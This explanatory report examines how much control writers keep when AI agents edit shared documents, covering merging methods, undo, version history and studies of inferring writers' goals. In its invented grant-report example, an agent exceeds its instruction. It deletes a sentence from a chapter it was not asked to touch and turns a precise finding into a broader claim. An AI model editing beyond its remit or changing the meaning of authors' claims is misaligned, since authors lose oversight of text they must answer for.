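# AI agents as co-authors in shared documents: how much control writers keep

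## Shared editors, writing agents and what control means

A shared editor is a program in which several people can read, comment on and change one document, often at the same time. Google Docs is the best-known example, and Microsoft Word works the same way for files stored online. A writing agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can carry out several steps on a document, such as searching, commenting and editing, after one instruction or none. Today's writing agents run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to generate new text. For most of the history of shared editors, only people used them. Software companies now add agents that work in the same file and can rewrite a paragraph an hour after its author left it. How much control the writers have over the text depends partly on settings that one of them chose for everyone.

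### The parts of a shared editor

Everyone who opens a document in a shared editor sees the same text, and what one person types appears on the others' screens within a moment. A live cursor, usually a coloured bar with a name on it, marks where each person is working.

A comment is a margin note tied to a stretch of text. Other people can reply to it, forming a thread, and close the thread once they have settled the matter. Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek note in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2026) that co-writers also use comments to plan and assign work, and that comments and edits carry social meaning. A writer may, for example, take a colleague's edit as criticism.

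Both people and agents can change the text of a shared document directly or propose a change for others to judge. A direct edit is a change that an agent makes to the text without waiting for anyone to accept it. A suggested edit appears as a tracked change or in a comment and takes effect only when a person accepts it.

The editor keeps a version history, which records earlier versions of the document, the time of each change and the account it came from. People use it to see what changed while they were away and to restore an earlier version if something went wrong.

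Access rights in a shared document determine what each person can do. A viewer can only read, a commenter can also leave comments and in some programs suggest edits, and an editor can change the text. An agent often works within the rights of the person who uses it. Google (2026), for instance, offers the comment features of Gemini, its AI assistant, only to people with edit access. But these rights were meant to distinguish between people, and they leave open whether an editor may have an agent work on chapters that colleagues wrote.

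### From group editors to agents in the file

Shared editing came out of research laboratories. Ellis, Gibbs and Rein (1991) described GROVE, an outline editor they built at MCC, an American research consortium. Multi-user editors of the time typically divided a document into segments and let only one person write in each segment. GROVE had no locks, and by default everyone could see and edit everything, down to the single keystroke, although users could make an item private or read-only. The bottom of the window showed pictures of the people present.

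New users of GROVE asked whether editing without locks would be chaotic. Ellis and colleagues listed fifteen sessions of two to six people and found that collisions were surprisingly rare. One user recalled knowing where the others were working and staying away from those parts. The evidence is thin, because the developers were observing their own tool and were its users in the early sessions. But editing without locks became the norm, and their explanation of why it worked is still useful. They credited social protocols, habits that a group agrees on and the software does not enforce, such as saying aloud that one is about to scroll the shared window. Technological protocols, by contrast, are rules built into the program, which guarantee that everyone follows the procedure but can be too rigid for a particular group. When nobody in a GROVE session explained an action, the others wondered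 "Who is doing this?" and "Why is this being changed?"

Ellis and colleagues also described Liza, part of a toolkit for group work and a distant ancestor of the writing agent. When Liza joined a session, a picture of an android appeared beside those of the human participants. A set of rules then monitored the session and suggested changes to content or form. They thought AI might in the long run be among the most important contributions to group software, and saw the challenge as making its activity "procedurally and socially desirable to the participants".

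For the next three decades, however, automated tools mostly helped individual writers. Spelling and grammar checkers marked errors. Autocomplete suggested the next few words, which the writer could accept with one key or ignore by typing on. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people began to get whole paragraphs from a chat window, usually separate from the document. Lehmann and colleagues describe how this makes teamwork harder, because a co-writer has to leave the shared workspace, then remember what the AI produced, work it into the text and tell the others about it. The others see the finished paragraph but not the request that produced it. One advantage was that no machine-written sentence entered the document until somebody pasted it in.

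Research had the same bias. For *A Design Space for Intelligent and Interactive Writing Assistants*, Lee, Gero and colleagues (2024) surveyed 115 papers, chosen from 419 they had retrieved from two large computing archives in August 2023. According to Lehmann and colleagues, none of the survey's 115 tools is designed for several writers working with AI. Where the word "collaborative" appears, it refers to one person writing with a model, or to two models that make paired suggestions. This is limited evidence of a gap, because Lee and colleagues deliberately excluded collaborative tools to focus on a single user and a system. Lehmann and colleagues also looked outside the survey and found one exception, SAGA, in which two people and the language model GPT-3 took turns adding lines to a story. The gap in the research of those years was therefore probably real, although the survey alone cannot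 establish it.

Office software has since moved past it. Maruccia reports in *Microsoft rolls out Copilot "vibe working" mode for Word, Excel, and PowerPoint* that Microsoft introduced an agent mode for Copilot, its AI assistant, in 2025 and has since switched it on by default in Word for several kinds of subscriber. Earlier versions mostly assisted a person who did the editing. At the end of 2026, Google's Gemini can summarise colleagues' comments and turn them into suggested edits, and Microsoft (2026) has put full Word editing inside the Copilot app. Amazon plans to preview its own editor, Quick Docs, in December, with an agent that makes tracked edits and has its own cursor, according to the company's statement in CBS News' *Amazon introduces docs, sheets and slides tools*.

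### Six powers

Writers can have some kinds of control over a writing agent without having others. This report distinguishes six: the power to start the agent, set its goal and scope, see what it did, refuse a change, undo a change, and remain the author of what is said.

A writer who controls when an agent starts can also leave it off. Amazon's new editors, for example, also work without the AI assistant (Exame, *Amazon lança seu próprio ‘Office’ com IA*, 2026). Writers lose some of this control when an agent is proactive, meaning that it offers help or acts without being asked at that moment. They also lose some in a shared document, because a colleague can instruct an agent to work on everybody's text.

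An agent's goal is the result it should produce. Its reach is the set of passages it may change and the other material it may read, such as a folder of earlier reports or somebody's email. Writers tend to state the goal and forget the reach. For example, a writer who tells an agent to "make this shorter" hasn't said whether it may change the footnotes. A collateral change is a change to a part of the document that the instruction did not cover.

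To see what an agent did, a writer needs attribution, which is a record of which person or agent made each change and on whose instruction. That record does not include the reason for the change. Ellis and colleagues experimented with a display that showed other people's edits in progress as small clouds over the old text, and new text in bright blue that slowly turned black. A reader could see where the text was changing and how recently, but would still have had to ask why. According to Amazon, each change that its agent proposes unasked comes with a link to the source of the new information, which would partly explain the change (Exame, 2026).

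Refusing an agent's edit before it takes effect and reversing it afterwards have very different results when nobody reviews the edit. An unread suggestion leaves the old text in place, while an unread direct edit leaves the new text. Android Authority, in *Gemini can now read, respond to, and make changes based on comments* (2026), found that Gemini in Google Docs posts and changes nothing until the user decides to proceed. The prototype by Lehmann and colleagues, which 14 teams tried for a week, is stricter because its agents write comments and never edit the text. In other tools, an approval mode may determine whether the agent must ask before each change. These controls don't help much if a tired writer accepts eighty suggestions with one click.

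Remaining the author is the hardest of the six to define, because no editor feature corresponds to it. Part of it is psychological ownership, a writer's sense that a text is their own, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire. The other part is answerability. Readers will assume the writer means what the document says, whoever or whatever produced the sentence, and a writer who has accepted each small change may still end up asserting something they would never have written.

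Most of these powers closely resemble dimensions among the 35 into which Lee and colleagues divide the design of writing tools. They include whether the user or the system initiates, how the user steers, what data the system can read, whether machine text looks different on screen, how the user integrates the output, and the user's sense of agency and ownership. The list does not include reversing a change. This omission is minor when there is one writer, since the ordinary undo command covers most cases, but it is serious in a shared document where colleagues have since built on the change.

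### A grant report

An invented example shows how these powers can be split. Ruth, Tomasz and Ines work for a charity that runs reading clubs in schools, and they must write a report for a foundation on its grant. Ruth writes the chapter on results, Ines writes the chapter on the budget, and Tomasz coordinates. When Ines finishes her chapter, Tomasz changes her access from editor to commenter so that the figures don't change. He and Ruth remain editors.

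On Thursday evening Tomasz tells a writing agent to cut the results chapter to two pages and follow the foundation's guidelines. He has set it to make direct edits, and he logs off. The agent makes some forty changes, most of them improvements. But it changes Ruth's sentence "Reading scores rose in seven of the eleven schools" to "Reading scores rose across the participating schools". It also deletes a sentence about unspent money from the budget chapter, which the instruction did not mention, because under the guidelines unspent money is reported on a separate form. Early on Friday Tomasz writes the summary for the first page and takes the claim about reading scores from the shortened chapter.

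Ruth opens the document an hour later. In this editor, only people with editor rights can open the version history, which lists the forty changes under Tomasz's name with a mark for the agent. Ines sees only that her sentence is missing.

| Power | Tomasz | Ruth | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the agent | Yes | Yes, but nobody asked her about this run | No |
| Set its goal and reach | Yes, though he left the reach vague | Not for this run | No |
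| See what it did | Yes, but he has not looked | What changed, but not why | Only that a sentence has gone |
| Refuse a change | Gave it up when he chose direct edits | No | No |
| Reverse a change | Yes | Yes, but the summary repeats the new claim | Can only ask a colleague |
| Remain the author | Signs changes he has not read | Signs a claim she did not make | Signs a budget chapter with a gap |

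Ruth has the highest rights that the shared editor grants to a writer, but she had no chance to refuse the new sentence about reading scores. Tomasz holds more of the six powers than anyone else, but he knows less than Ruth about what is now in the report. If Tomasz had chosen suggested edits, he and Ruth could both have rejected the sentence, though Ines could not have. Whichever of Tomasz and Ruth clicked first would have decided for the other.

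The agent matters even though Tomasz could have stayed late and made the same forty changes by hand, leaving Ruth to find the same report on Friday. The software would have allowed either, and anyone who shares a document already trusts colleagues not to do this. But Tomasz would have had to read Ruth's sentence to rewrite it, and Ruth could have asked him what he had in mind. He might also have hesitated to touch the budget, knowing that it was Ines's chapter. GROVE could do without locks because its users had that kind of hesitation. A language model may have learned some norms for editing other people's work from its training, but the three colleagues never agreed on any with it. They can count only on those that somebody has put into its instructions or that the editor enforces.

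## How an agent's edits are merged with other people's, and undone

When Tomasz's agent shortened the results chapter on Thursday evening, nobody else was writing. If Ruth had still been at work, the shared editor would have had to combine her changes with the agent's. Editors do this with methods researchers designed for people, who mostly change text they are looking at. An agent changes text it read some time ago, often a lot of it at once. Both differences make the agent's edits harder to merge and to undo.

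### Merging two people's edits

Each person's device keeps its own copy of a shared document. It applies that person's typing without waiting for the network, then sends the change to the other devices. Two people can therefore change the same text before either receives the other's edit.

*Collaborative Text Editing with Eg-walker* (Gentle and Kleppmann, 2024) illustrates the problem with two users who both start from the text "Helo". Positions count from zero, so the o is at position 3. The first user inserts the missing l at position 3. At the same moment, the second user inserts an exclamation mark at position 4, the end of the word. The second user's device can apply the first user's edit as it arrives. But on the first user's device, the extra l has pushed the o to position 4, so an exclamation mark inserted there lands before the o.

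| | First user's copy | Second user's copy |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Helo | Helo |
| After each user's own edit | Hello | Helo! |
| After the other's edit, applied as sent | Hell!o | Hello! |
| After the other's edit, applied with OT | Hello! | Hello! |

Operational transformation (OT) adjusts each incoming edit for edits its sender had not seen. Suppose one user's device receives the instruction "insert ! at position 4" after that user has added a character before position 4. The device changes the instruction to "insert ! at position 5". *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) traces the technique to GROVE, an outline editor without locks, and Google Docs still uses a form of it. OT is fast while everyone is online and few edits overlap. But when two copies each have many edits that the other lacks, the software must adjust every edit on one side for every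 edit on the other, and the work grows at least with the square of the number of edits. In a test by Gentle and Kleppmann, one real document took an hour to merge with OT and 24 milliseconds with their own algorithm, Eg-walker. That difference could matter if agents start to work on separate copies for hours at a time.

A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) is a way of storing a document so that simultaneous edits merge into the same result on every screen. In a CRDT for text, every character has a permanent identifier, and edits refer to identifiers instead of positions. The first user's edit becomes "insert l after the existing l" and the second user's becomes "insert ! after the o". These edits can be applied in either order without adjustment. Some CRDTs also keep the identifiers of deleted characters, called tombstones, so that an edit next to a deleted character can still be placed.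 Storing this extra information takes memory. Gentle and Kleppmann found that even the best existing CRDTs used more than ten times as much memory as OT, which they give as the reason Google Docs, Microsoft Office and Overleaf use OT. Several developers who have published accounts of adding agents to shared editors use Yjs, an open-source CRDT library.

Two people may also insert text at the same spot. Every device then has to put the insertions in the same order, and a badly designed rule can mix two sentences together letter by letter. *Interleaving anomalies in collaborative text editors* (2019) showed this flaw in several published algorithms and proposed a definition of correct merging that ruled it out. A few years later, its authors added a notice that no algorithm can satisfy their definition and that one of their algorithms does not guarantee identical copies across devices.

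### An edit that arrives forty seconds late

Agents are prone to stale edits, which are edits based on a version of the text that others have since changed. An agent reads the text and then spends seconds or minutes generating a new version before writing it, whereas a person who corrects a figure normally sees the current sentence while typing.

Suppose the grant report contains the sentence "Attendance at the clubs rose by 12% over the course of the year." Tomasz asks an agent to tighten it, and the agent reads it at 10:00:00. At 10:00:20 Ruth corrects 12% to 15% by deleting the 2 and typing a 5. At 10:00:40 the agent returns "Attendance at the clubs rose by 12% over the year." The outcome depends on how the software puts the agent's version into the document.

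| What the software does at 10:00:40 | What the report then contains |
|---|---|
| Deletes the sentence as it now stands and inserts the agent's version | "… rose by 12% over the year." |
| Deletes only the characters that the agent read and inserts the agent's version | "… rose by 12% over the year.", with a stray 5 beside it |
| Compares the agent's version with the current text and enters the differences | "… rose by 12% over the year." |
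| Compares the agent's version with the text that the agent read and enters the differences | "… rose by 15% over the year." |

If the software deletes the sentence as it currently stands, Ruth's correction is deleted too. Engineers call this a lost update, and databases have had to guard against it since the 1970s. *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem* (2026) describes a recent case in which two database files for one project had the same name but different contents, and the second silently overwrote the first. If the software instead deletes only the text the agent read at 10:00:00, the 5 survives because it was added later, but the rest of the number is gone.

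Entering just the differences is safer only if the software compares the agent's version with the text that the agent read. The only difference is then the missing phrase "course of the", so the software deletes those words and leaves Ruth's 15% alone. If it uses the current text for the comparison instead, her 15% also counts as a difference, and the software changes it back to 12%.

Sim is a program that lets several people and an agent edit the same file. Its developers report that the software at first replaced the whole document each time the agent produced a few more words, which erased whatever a colleague had just typed. The agent now works in a separate copy that nobody else edits. The software identifies each small change in that copy and sends only the change to the shared document, as if another user had made it.

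Small operations still go wrong when the agent and a colleague change the same words. If the agent had replaced "12%" with "about an eighth", its edit would have deleted the old number and left Ruth's 5 attached to the new phrase. The sentence might then read "rose by about an eighth5 over the year", which is at least easy to spot as an error.

### The same text on every screen

"Conflict-free" merging guarantees only convergence. Gentle and Kleppmann define this to mean that any two copies that have received the same edits contain the same characters, even if the edits arrived in a different order. They point out that in principle any fixed rule for computing the text from its edits would achieve this. A rule that always produced a blank page would qualify. A useful editor must also keep what people typed and put it where they meant it to go, but no merging rule checks whether the merged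 text is true or makes sense.

Suppose the agent had tightened the sentence and added "just short of our target of 13%". With small operations, its edit and Ruth's would merge into "Attendance at the clubs rose by 15% over the year, just short of our target of 13%." Every screen would show this absurd sentence, which nobody wrote, and the editor would give no warning because the two edits touched different characters.

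*CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025) gives a rough idea of how often something similar happens in programming. In 600 trials, AI agents wrote small web applications in a shared CRDT document. In half of them, several agents worked in parallel. Every copy converged and no merge failed. Pugachev then inspected 60 trials by hand and estimated that 5% to 10% had semantic conflicts, such as two declarations of the same item. This estimate is shaky because the paper also gives figures of 20% for simple tasks and 80% for complex ones, without explaining how they fit the overall rate. There is no reason to expect the same rate in prose, where such conflicts are also harder to count. Standard programming tools can flag a duplicate declaration, but somebody has to read a sentence to notice that it wrongly describes 15% as short of 13%.

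One response is to show people the conflicts that a CRDT would otherwise settle silently. In *Semantic Conflict Model for Collaborative Data Structures*, Semenov and Aksenov (2026) criticize this settling as "implicit and opaque to users". Their model tracks which edits depend on which others and brings conflicting ones together for people to resolve explicitly. So far they have demonstrated it on simple stored values. Detecting that a target depends on a percentage would be much harder.

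### How developers connect agents to documents

An agent that can only comment, like those Lehmann and colleagues built, leaves the merging to people. Developers who let agents edit have to decide where the agent works and how its changes enter the text.

Some systems make the agent a participant in the live session. *AI agents as CRDT peers* (Willis, 2026) describes a demonstration editor from the software company Electric, in which an agent called Electra has a visible cursor and a status of thinking, composing or idle. The language model works through tools that resemble a person's actions, rather than handling the stored document directly: it gets a snapshot of the text, searches for exact words, places its cursor there and inserts new text. The search results refer to character identifiers, so the agent's cursor stays in the right place while colleagues type above it. Electra runs on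 a server and can keep editing after everyone has closed the document. Stopping it also halts any edit in progress.

This design lets colleagues see where the agent is working and keep away, restoring a cue that GROVE's users relied on. But the agent does not automatically keep away from them, and the cursor does not help when nobody is viewing the document. A stable position also does not update what the agent has read, so Electra could put its sentence in the right place and still repeat the old figure.

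Other systems let the agent work on a separate file. The software exports the document, the agent edits the copy, and the software turns each difference between the two versions into a suggested edit. Willis mentions Patchwork, a project of the research group Ink & Switch, as an attempt to let agents work while people are away and leave changes for later review. Some writers already prefer to work apart. Ink & Switch interviewed eight people who regularly write with others, and several found live collaboration stressful. Some disliked being watched while their work was still messy, and some were annoyed when a collaborator acted on suggestions before the editing pass was finished.

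Waiting for review makes the staleness worse, however, because other people may change a paragraph while a suggestion for it sits overnight. The reviewer may at least notice that the proposal has 12% where the text has 15%. Converting between a document and a plain file can also cause damage. Sim stores its files as Markdown, a plain-text format in which extra blank lines have no meaning. Its editor turned every blank line into an empty paragraph, adding nearly two thousand of them to one document.

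Software can also break the agent's changes into pieces as small as keystrokes. Macro's *Agents Attacking Documents with CRDTs* describes a first version in which a language model replaced whole blocks of a document. Macro withdrew it because the model either rewrote far more than the user had asked for or missed the point of the request. In the current version, a supervising model plans the changes and hands them to cheaper models, which make tiny edits. The software streams these edits to everyone as if a person were typing. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, gives its agent coarser commands that replace, insert or remove one element of a page. If that element is a paragraph, replacing it puts a colleague's correction at the same risk as replacing any other whole passage.

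An agent's edits are easier to follow when they appear letter by letter than when a whole block changes at once. But typed edits may also mislead colleagues, who will tend to assume that whoever is typing can see the current text.

These developers disagree about whether an agent needs rules of its own. Willis thinks it doesn't, and Sim's developers advise others to stop treating the agent as special. But Mani reports in *CRDTs Are Not Enough When Your Coworker Is an AI Agent* that when ProductNow treated agents as ordinary participants in its shared editor, they repeatedly overwrote sections that people were editing. ProductNow now requires an agent to obtain a temporary lock on a section before writing. If a person is active in that section, the software first asks for approval. If the agent's version is out of date, the agent must reread the section. The lock expires, after 90 seconds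 in Mani's example, and a person can remove the agent at any time.

None of these accounts includes measurements, so they can't show how often agents and people interfere with each other's work in ordinary use. They also concern somewhat different problems. Sim's tests checked that the copies matched and that an agent's edits didn't erase a colleague's typing, which small operations can largely achieve. Mani objects to an agent writing in that section at that moment, which no merging method prevents. Sim also makes an exception to equal treatment by blocking the person who starts the agent from typing in the document until it finishes.

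Locks also have drawbacks. According to a post on marijnhaverbeke.nl about ProseMirror, a toolkit for building editors, they force people to think about locks and wait for them. Mani concedes that a short lock may expire while the agent is still generating, and that a long one lets a stalled agent block the section.

A program can also catch edits based on an outdated version without locking anything. tianpan.co's *The Dual-Writer Race* (2026) describes how Google Calendar does this. A program that reads an event receives a version label, which it can send back with its change. If somebody has altered the event in the meantime, the server refuses the change, and the program has to read the event again and retry. This kind of check covers only the part that the agent is about to change. If an agent reads the results chapter and somebody corrects that chapter before the agent writes the summary,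 a check on the summary finds nothing wrong. *S-Bus* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, therefore reconstructs what each agent has read, including the parts it does not edit.

### Undo when the latest change is somebody else's

In a single-user program, undo reverses the latest change, but in a shared document that change may be someone else's. With global undo, which reverses the latest change by anyone, a writer trying to undo a typo might delete a sentence that a co-author has just finished. Per-user undo avoids this by reversing only the user's own latest change. An agent's edit is an awkward case for per-user undo because the user asked for the edit but did not type it.

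Sim's developers keep the agent's edits out of everyone's undo history. Otherwise, they explain, someone who pressed undo would step back through the agent's output a fragment at a time. Agent-Native's *Real-Time Collaboration*, the documentation for a toolkit for building such programs, also says that the agent's edits won't affect the user's undo history. This protects people's own work, but a writer who dislikes the agent's changes can't remove them with the ordinary undo command.

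On the feedback forum of Taskade, a project-planning program, a user called narek complained in *Taskade Actions* that users could not reverse an agent's changes. A Taskade employee agreed that the program needed this feature. The employee said that Taskade already had a version history for documents, but that reversing an agent's actions with one click was a separate, more complex feature.

Narek wanted selective undo, which reverses chosen changes and keeps everything that came later. To do this, the editor must label each change with the agent run that produced it and keep a copy of any text the run deleted. It can then remove the run's insertions and restore its deletions.

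How well this works depends on the size of the agent's edits. Suppose that this time the agent tightens the attendance sentence at ten, Ruth corrects the figure from 12% to 15% at eleven, and Tomasz reverses the agent's run at noon. If the agent deleted only "course of the", undo puts those words back and Ruth's figure stays. If the agent replaced the whole sentence, undo removes the new sentence, along with Ruth's correction, and restores the old one with 12%.

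Developers at Sim tested what happens when an agent deletes a paragraph while a colleague is typing in it. They expected the colleague's words to disappear, but Yjs kept them and attached them to the nearest surviving text. Undoing an agent's insertion also deletes text, so it can strand a person's words in the same way. Editing software could leave those words as fragments, delete them along with the agent's passage, or ask the user what to do. Asking keeps the decision with a person but could mean a long list of questions after a run of forty changes.

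Even a perfect selective undo would reverse only the agent's own edits. The claim about reading scores would remain in the summary, where Tomasz copied it.

### What version history recovers

Going back to an earlier version can remove an error of that sort because it restores the whole document, including the summary. Liveblocks' *Agentic editing*, a guide for developers who build shared editors with the company's tools, recommends saving a version just before each change by an agent. Restoring that version brings back everything the agent altered or deleted, even if nobody has noticed the damage. Ines would get back her missing sentence about unspent money without having to look for it.

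The restored version, however, contains nothing that people have written since. If Tomasz restored Thursday evening's version on Friday afternoon, he would remove the false claim from the summary, but also the rest of the summary and all of Ruth's work that day. If the editor also saves the Friday version, that work isn't lost, but someone has to copy it back in. The more cautious method is to keep the current text and replace only the damaged passages with their earlier wording, but someone has to find those passages first. If another agent is still working on the document, it may change the restored passages again.

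Comparing the versions saved before and after an agent's run shows everything that changed in between, including any edits a colleague made. Only a label on each change can separate the colleague's edits from the agent's. Zed's *Software Is Made Between Commits* describes a more informative history for programmers, in which the company stores each edit with the message that produced it, so a programmer can find the conversation behind any line of code. With such a record, Ruth could have traced the altered sentence about reading scores to Tomasz's instruction and seen that he had asked for two pages but not for a stronger claim.

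## How an agent works out what the writer wants

Tomasz asked his agent for two pages that followed the foundation's guidelines. He did not tell it which findings had to stay or how cautious the claims should be. A colleague with the same instruction could have asked Ruth. An agent usually fills such gaps from whatever else it can read. This works best when the document already contains the answer. It is less reliable when the agent has to guess what someone is thinking, and when co-authors disagree, there may be no right answer.

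### The available evidence

An agent inside a shared editor may have six kinds of evidence about what a writer wants. "Memory" in the last row means notes the software keeps from earlier sessions.

| Evidence | What it might suggest in the grant report | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | The results chapter should fit on two pages | Which findings can go |
| Surrounding text and formatting | Ruth gives exact counts of schools | Whether that is a rule or a habit |
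| Comments | Ines wants to explain the unspent money | Whether the others agree |
| Past edits | Ruth changes "pupils" to "children" | Whether she would do so in a quotation |
| Typing behaviour | Ruth has stopped typing and scrolled up | Whether she is stuck or checking something |
| Linked files and memory | Last year's report opened with a list of results | Whether the foundation liked it |

Co-authors don't all have access to the same evidence. If Tomasz links his email, the agent could put the contents of a message from the foundation into Ruth's chapter, even though she has never seen the message. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) treats this as a basic difficulty of sharing an agent, because the agent may see more than any one of its users and has to determine what it may use and what it may reveal to whom.

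### When the answer is already in the document

In *WordInferBench*, Ding, Park and colleagues (2026) tested a relatively simple kind of inference. They collected real Word documents from the web and looked for objects, such as tables, headers or pictures, with an identically formatted twin in the same document. They reset one of each pair to Word's default formatting and asked an agent to restore it. The agent never saw the original, which they used only for scoring.

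Each of the 280 tasks came with three instructions. A descriptive instruction lists every change, such as setting a picture's brightness to 0.85 and its contrast to 0.15. A referential instruction names another object to match, such as the picture on page 3. An inferential instruction names only the object to fix, so the agent must find a suitable example in the document and work out which properties to copy.

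The six systems were coding agents, which edit a Word file by writing and running small programs. Nine paid annotators did the same tasks by hand in Word, without a time limit. A task counted as passed only if every property that needed changing was correct.

| Who did the editing | Descriptive | Referential | Inferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 50.0% | 43.3% | 34.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 62.9% | 77.1% | 40.7% |
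| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 56.8% | 29.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 55.4% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Code with GLM 5.2 | 31.4% | 56.4% | 20.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 41.4% | 32.1% | 23.2% |
| Kimi CLI with Kimi K2.6 | 37.5% | 41.8% | 15.4% |

All six systems did worst when they had to infer the formatting. Four did better with an example to match than with a complete list of changes. Ding and colleagues suggest that copying properties from one object to another is easier for a program than translating a description into Word's commands. Writers may therefore get better results by pointing to a good example than by describing the formatting they want.

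The test was strict, as the human scores show. On the inferential tasks, people got more of the individual properties right than the best agent (70.1% compared with 59.3%) but passed less often. The changes they made were mostly correct, but they overlooked others, and a single omission fails the task. So does a wrong cell margin in a table, although few readers would notice it.

In a follow-up test, Codex with GPT-5.5 only had to pick an object to imitate, and it chose a correct one 81.2% of the time. Always taking the nearest object of the same type would have worked in 50.6% of cases. The same system passed only 25.7% of the full inferential tasks, so choosing the wrong example can explain only a minority of its failures. It also has to notice every relevant property and set each one correctly, and looking at the page is not enough for this. When GPT-5.5 compared screenshots of the reset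 and original documents using a checklist of 81 properties, it found about a third of the differences. It usually caught changes of colour but often missed changes in line spacing.

These scores cover only the object that the agent was supposed to fix. A separate check tested whether the rest of the document had stayed the same, and the best system failed it in about a tenth of the inferential tasks. Every task also has a correct answer somewhere in the document, which is true of the format of Ruth's tables but not of how boldly she should state her results.

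### Guessing a goal from the screen

Writers often want help with something that has no example to follow elsewhere in the document. In *Just-In-Time Objectives*, Lam, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to infer a person's current goal from a single screenshot. A language model that can read images estimates what kind of task is on the screen, how far along it is and who the audience might be. It then proposes several goals, each with a name, a description of one or two sentences and a weight from 1 to 10 for its likely importance.

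The software adds the highest-weighted goal to the instructions for a second step, in which a model generates several ways to help. The software then scores these against the same goal and keeps the best one. In Poppins, the browser extension that Lam and colleagues built, users can see the inferred goals and choose another, rewrite one or add their own, so they have some control over a goal they did not initially state.

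One participant submitted a screenshot of a draft handbook for teaching assistants. Someone had left an unresolved comment in the margin asking for a clearer account of the assistants' role. The software inferred the goal "Enhance TA role description" and offered concrete examples to add. Without an inferred goal, the same language model gave advice that was relevant to such a handbook but did not address the comment.

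In one study, 14 people rated goals inferred from screenshots of their own work. In a second study, 205 people did the same online. Both groups rated roughly three-quarters of the goals as accurate or very accurate. They preferred help generated with an inferred goal to help generated without one in 71% to 86% of comparisons in the first study and 66% to 71% in the second.

But an accurate goal may not be the most important one. The online participants also saw the three highest-weighted goals in random order and could pick the most important or write their own. They picked the highest-weighted goal in only 42.9% of cases. They wrote their own in about 2%, although Lam and colleagues point out that this may partly reflect the extra effort. The participants had also chosen screenshots of moments when they thought AI might help, which probably made the goals easier to guess.

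It is also hard to tell whether the software detects a goal or supplies one. In a smaller study of 17 people, one participant arrived without any goals and said of a goal Poppins suggested, "I just didn't know until I saw it". Such a suggestion may help somebody who is stuck, but a high accuracy rating from that person doesn't show that the software worked out what they already wanted.

### What typing behaviour adds

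A screenshot shows the text but not whether the writer has just typed a page or has been staring at one line, so some systems also record what writers do. Interpreting that behaviour requires an account of how people write.

Linda Flower and John Hayes published an influential model of how people write in 1981. It divides writing into six processes, and writers move back and forth among them instead of finishing one before starting the next. Three belong to planning: setting goals, generating ideas and organizing them. The fourth, translating, means turning ideas into sentences. The last two, evaluating and revising, make up reviewing.

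In *AToM CoWriter*, Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues (2026) used this model to connect typing behaviour with kinds of help. They first had 16 engineers each spend 40 minutes writing a short story in Japanese. The editor logged their keystrokes, deletions, scrolling and cursor movements. When a writer stopped typing for ten seconds, it asked whether they were stuck. Writers who said yes chose one of the six processes and described aloud what was difficult and what help they wanted.

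In the 152 reports, difficulty with setting goals came up about 8 minutes into the session on average, and difficulty with revising after about 36. People wrote more than 20 characters a minute around when they were stuck for ideas, but fewer than 5 when they were stuck organizing them. They scrolled and moved the cursor most when revising. They typically paused for 76 seconds before reporting difficulty with setting goals and 12 seconds before reporting difficulty with evaluating.

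Yoshida and colleagues listed fourteen kinds of help, based on these reports and a review of 28 papers. The list includes suggesting ideas, turning notes into a plot outline, continuing a sentence, commenting on a draft and correcting errors. Three of the fourteen came only from the papers, as nobody in the study had asked for a synopsis, a summary or a score out of 100.

The finished program, AToM CoWriter, turns its recent measurements into phrases such as "writing speed is relatively high". Every 30 seconds it sends these phrases and the text to a language model, which estimates which of the six processes the writer is engaged in. Once the writer has not typed for 20 seconds, a main agent uses that estimate to choose up to three of fourteen specialised agents, one for each kind of help. If the estimate is organizing, for example, the main agent might choose the one that makes an outline.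 The chosen agents prepare their suggestions in the background, and a small dot shows when something is ready. Offering up to three suggestions makes it more likely that one is useful if the estimate is wrong. Writers can also press a help button or type a request.

On the 152 reports, the language model named the process that the writer had chosen 54% of the time, compared with 47% when it had only the text. When it only had to distinguish planning, translating and reviewing, it was right 79% of the time, compared with 74% with the text alone.

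These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The model's instructions described patterns that the researchers had found in the same 152 reports, and included an estimate that about 40% of the reports concerned generating ideas. By that estimate, a program that always answered "generating" would have been right about that often, and one that always answered "planning" about 65% of the time. The test also covered only moments when writers said they were stuck, but AToM CoWriter must also interpret ordinary pauses.

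Another 21 sessions tested the whole program. The participants were engineers at one technology company, and 14 of them had been in the earlier study. Each wrote two short stories, spending 20 to 25 minutes on each one.

Eleven of the participants compared AToM CoWriter with an ordinary chat window. They rated it significantly higher for expressiveness, but ratings of workload, control and ownership did not differ significantly. A study this small could easily miss a real difference in those ratings. One participant valued being able to choose quickly from five or six ideas, while another found it "meddlesome" when the program acted on its own. Because AToM CoWriter both chose what help to give and offered it unasked, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

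The other ten participants tested the inference itself. They used two versions that both offered help unasked, but only one used typing behaviour to estimate the writing process. They opened 20.5% of the suggestions that version placed in their text, compared with 7.4% for the other. The difference may be due to chance, because it was no longer statistically significant after Yoshida and colleagues corrected for testing several measures (p = 0.094). Most participants did not notice a difference between the versions. Opening a suggestion shows that it attracted attention, but not that the estimate was correct.

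### One pause, three explanations

Typing behaviour is ambiguous even when the software records it perfectly. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) point out that a pause may mean the writer is concentrating, has run out of ideas or is reviewing what they have just written.

An invented example shows how much a second signal can help. Suppose that when Ruth pauses, she is thinking 60% of the time, stuck 25% of the time and rereading 15% of the time. She scrolls up after 10% of pauses to think, 20% of pauses when she is stuck and 70% of pauses to reread. This time, she scrolls up. Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities on new evidence, multiplies the two figures for each state and divides each product by the sum of all three, 0.215. The probability that she is rereading rises from 15% to about 49%.

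| What Ruth is doing | Probability before she scrolls | Chance that she would scroll up | Product | Probability after she scrolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.060 | 0.28 |
| Stuck | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.23 |
| Rereading | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.105 | 0.49 |

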